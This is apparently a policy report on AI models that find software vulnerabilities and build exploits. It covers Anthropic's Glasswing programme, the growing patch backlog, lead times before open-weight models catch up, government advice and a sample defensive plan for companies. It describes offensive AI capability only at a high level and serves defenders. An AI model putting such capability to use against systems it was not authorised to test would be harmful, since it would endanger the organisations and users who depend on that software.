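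OpenAI's equivalents are its Daybreak programme and its early limits on access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. RUSI, a London defence think tank, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a vulnerability-finding system from the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group as evidence that this kind of ability will spread. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals in October, creating three tiers of access.

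In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to patch. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly.

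Anthropic itself searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches in May, so they can be compared with the November figures.

| | May 22nd | November 2nd |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
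| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in a little over five months. At that pace, the rest would take nearly four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check may be wrong.

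VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with the dashboard's total of 629 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Depending on which figure is right, between 88 and 96 percent of the reported flaws still had no known patch. Both figures support the conclusion that people can't fix flaws nearly as fast as the models find them.

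The main bottleneck is human work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down its reports. Its new service, OSS Scanner, offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck argues that this shifts the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports to the project. They rejected 19, about three-quarters, and confirmed six, all of low severity.

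Companies can patch flaws much faster in code they control. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By late May, volunteers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but having staff and permission to change the code probably matters more than having the best model.

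### Whether the head start was long enough

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests within a month, but defenders probably kept their head start because OpenAI still controlled access to its model. For attacks on networks, the head start lasted about seven months, until Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. That model matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The head start may be continuing for exploit-building, since nobody has shown that an open-weight model has caught up there.

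Seven months was long enough to deal with one flaw, but not the whole backlog. Under the usual 90-day deadline, a maintainer who received a report on April 7th had until July 6th, about four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. But a report sent at the end of October doesn't reach its deadline until late January 2027, well after attackers could download the model.

Other people may have been finding the same flaws, in which case attackers could find them too. VulnCheck had warned that others would find flaws first if Anthropic held them too long, and in November it counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, compared with two in September. The sudden rise may partly reflect bookkeeping, though, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

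A patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't include how many users have installed them. The results therefore show that Glasswing gave some software makers a useful head start, but not how many users are safer. Installation figures for a sample of the most serious patches, 30 and 90 days after release, would help to estimate that number.

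Defenders can also lose access to the AI models they use. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June. A hospital abroad that relied on one of them to check its software would have needed a substitute immediately.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. Toner argued that reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep it from most people. On this view, it is more realistic to use the delay to make society harder to harm. AISI similarly describes the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight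 models trail as "preparation time" for defenders.

The idea assumes that the first developer notices the ability and tells defenders about it, because any delay in doing either shortens the buffer. It also assumes that the developer keeps the model's weights secure, since a thief could end the buffer overnight, and that the ability doesn't first appear in an open-weight model, in which case there would be no buffer. Even if these assumptions hold, the buffer helps only with defences that take less time to build than it lasts.

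A sudden gain doesn't shorten the buffer between an ability appearing and attackers using it at scale, but it can ruin a plan that relied on a forecast. The company that needs 12 months to separate its network, and assumes a 10-month buffer, would plan to start two months before it expected the ability. If the ability arrived seven months early, roughly as far ahead as Mythos Preview was of Epoch AI's trend, attackers would be using it at scale seven months before the company finished. A steady rise that forecasters had underestimated by seven months would leave the company exposed for just as long.

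### Official advice in 2026

In May, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for patches that would address decades of neglected maintenance. On June 22nd the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, wrote about the speed of change in a joint statement addressed mainly to business leaders: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

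They recommended five actions:

- connect fewer systems to the internet, and isolate those that don't need to be connected
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication
- rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies acknowledged that none of the five measures was new. All are worth doing no matter when attacks get worse, so they are good advice for organisations that don't know the date. But the agencies gave no order of priority or deadlines, and a company with a small budget needs both.

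On December 1st, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date, according to KBY Technologies. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but somebody would still have to respond in time.

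The NCSC's first priority was systems that face the internet. Organisations should know which ones they have, maintain them fast enough to patch them "within hours (rather than days)", watch them for suspicious activity and be able to isolate and recover them. If they can't scan, patch or monitor an old system, they should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume somebody may already have broken into it. The last priority was to strengthen everything else, for example with passkeys, which replace passwords and are much harder to steal.

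Patching within hours is a demanding standard, because a company that skips testing to meet it may break its own systems. It makes most sense for internet-facing systems, which an attacker can reach without an earlier foothold. The Zero Energy results are weak evidence that faster patching helps, because it is unclear how much the missing patches helped the model. Zorz reports that the range's systems had only the patches available before September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them in November.

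### The case against planning around jumps

Some security experts think focusing on sudden jumps in AI hacking ability does harm. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, accepts that Mythos Preview is very good at finding bugs but argues, much as CSIS does, that most organisations are breached through ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords. A company that spends its budget defending against AI-built exploits may leave these weaknesses unfixed, though they are easier to exploit. The attacks of autumn 2026 support this argument.

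Too many patches can also make a company less safe. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. Suppose a company can install 100 patches a month and the number it receives rises from 100 to 500. After three months it would have a backlog of 1,200, and if it installed them in the order they arrived, an urgent one could wait for months. But if only 50 of each month's patches concerned internet-facing systems, the company could install those first and still have half its time left for the others. The overload is therefore a good reason to set priorities rather than ignore the warnings.

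Another objection is that alarm benefits the companies that raise it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. These criticisms are partly fair, because the evidence for a leap is strong for building exploits but not for finding flaws, and Anthropic earns money when companies use its models for security. But the low number of exploited flaws could also mean that the programme is working, since Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them.

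In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that defenders should care about how capable the models are, not how far one is ahead of the others. If rival models are just as good, the ability is spreading faster and the need to respond is greater. He also notes that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, which matters to users whether the cause was Mythos Preview or better tools around it. But he withdrew his earlier claim that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth, partly because finding flaws is not the same as combining enough of them to get in.

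The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Elze also thinks that faster exploit-building makes every delay in patching more dangerous, and recommends much the same basic measures as the Five Eyes agencies. Elze's history of earlier waves of attacks also supports starting some long projects early. For years, thieves broke into retailers' networks and copied card numbers from the memory of the tills. According to Elze, these thefts declined mainly because chip cards and encryption made the stolen data less useful, not because retailers got better at responding to alarms. Changes like these take years, so companies need to start them before the next jump in AI hacking ability.

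Organisations that haven't yet done the basics have the least reason to plan around jumps in AI hacking ability. News of a better model should rarely change what they do next. Such news matters more to organisations that have fixed the familiar weaknesses, because a model that can build new exploits threatens the defences they still rely on.

### A plan tied to test results

An organisation that can't predict the date can decide in advance which results it will act on. The sample plan below is for a medium-sized company. Its deadlines are based on the lead-time estimates of 5 to 10 months after a closed model shows an ability and 1 to 3 months after an open-weight model does.

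| Result | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | List internet-facing systems and disconnect those that nobody needs. Introduce passkeys and test the backups. Start separating the network, and buy only equipment that can receive updates | Start now |
| A closed model finishes any run on a range similar to the company's network | Redo the risk analysis, and take systems that staff can't patch off the internet | 1 month for the analysis, 5 months for the rest |
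| An open-weight model finishes any run on such a range | Put the emergency patch team on call every day, and patch internet-facing systems within hours | 1 month |
| Any model regularly succeeds against active defenders | Isolate the most important systems, and stop relying on alarms to catch intruders in time | 1 month |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a product the company uses, and no patch exists | Disconnect the product until a patch arrives | Same day |

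The plan counts a single finished run because attackers can try many companies and need to succeed against only a few. A company with a hardened network but nobody watching it should already have started its new risk analysis, because the Astra models solved Zero Energy. A company with only basic defences should also have its patch team on call, because Kimi K3.1 Pro finished some of its runs on Doing Life, whose defences are basic too. Testing the condition about active defenders requires a different kind of range from Zero Energy and Doing Life.

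False alarms matter more for some of these actions than for others. A new risk analysis is useful even if the threat grows slowly, so one published result is enough to justify it. Isolating important systems disrupts work every day, so the company might wait until a second tester confirms the result. It should also decide in advance when to end each action. For example, it could take the patch team off daily call once three months have passed without an overdue patch on an internet-facing system.

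The plan will fail if nobody runs the right tests. The company should act as if a model has met a condition when models already score near the maximum on every available test for it, or when nobody has tested the newest models for it in six months. Most small firms have nobody to follow these results, so an agency like the NCSC would have to announce when a model meets each condition.
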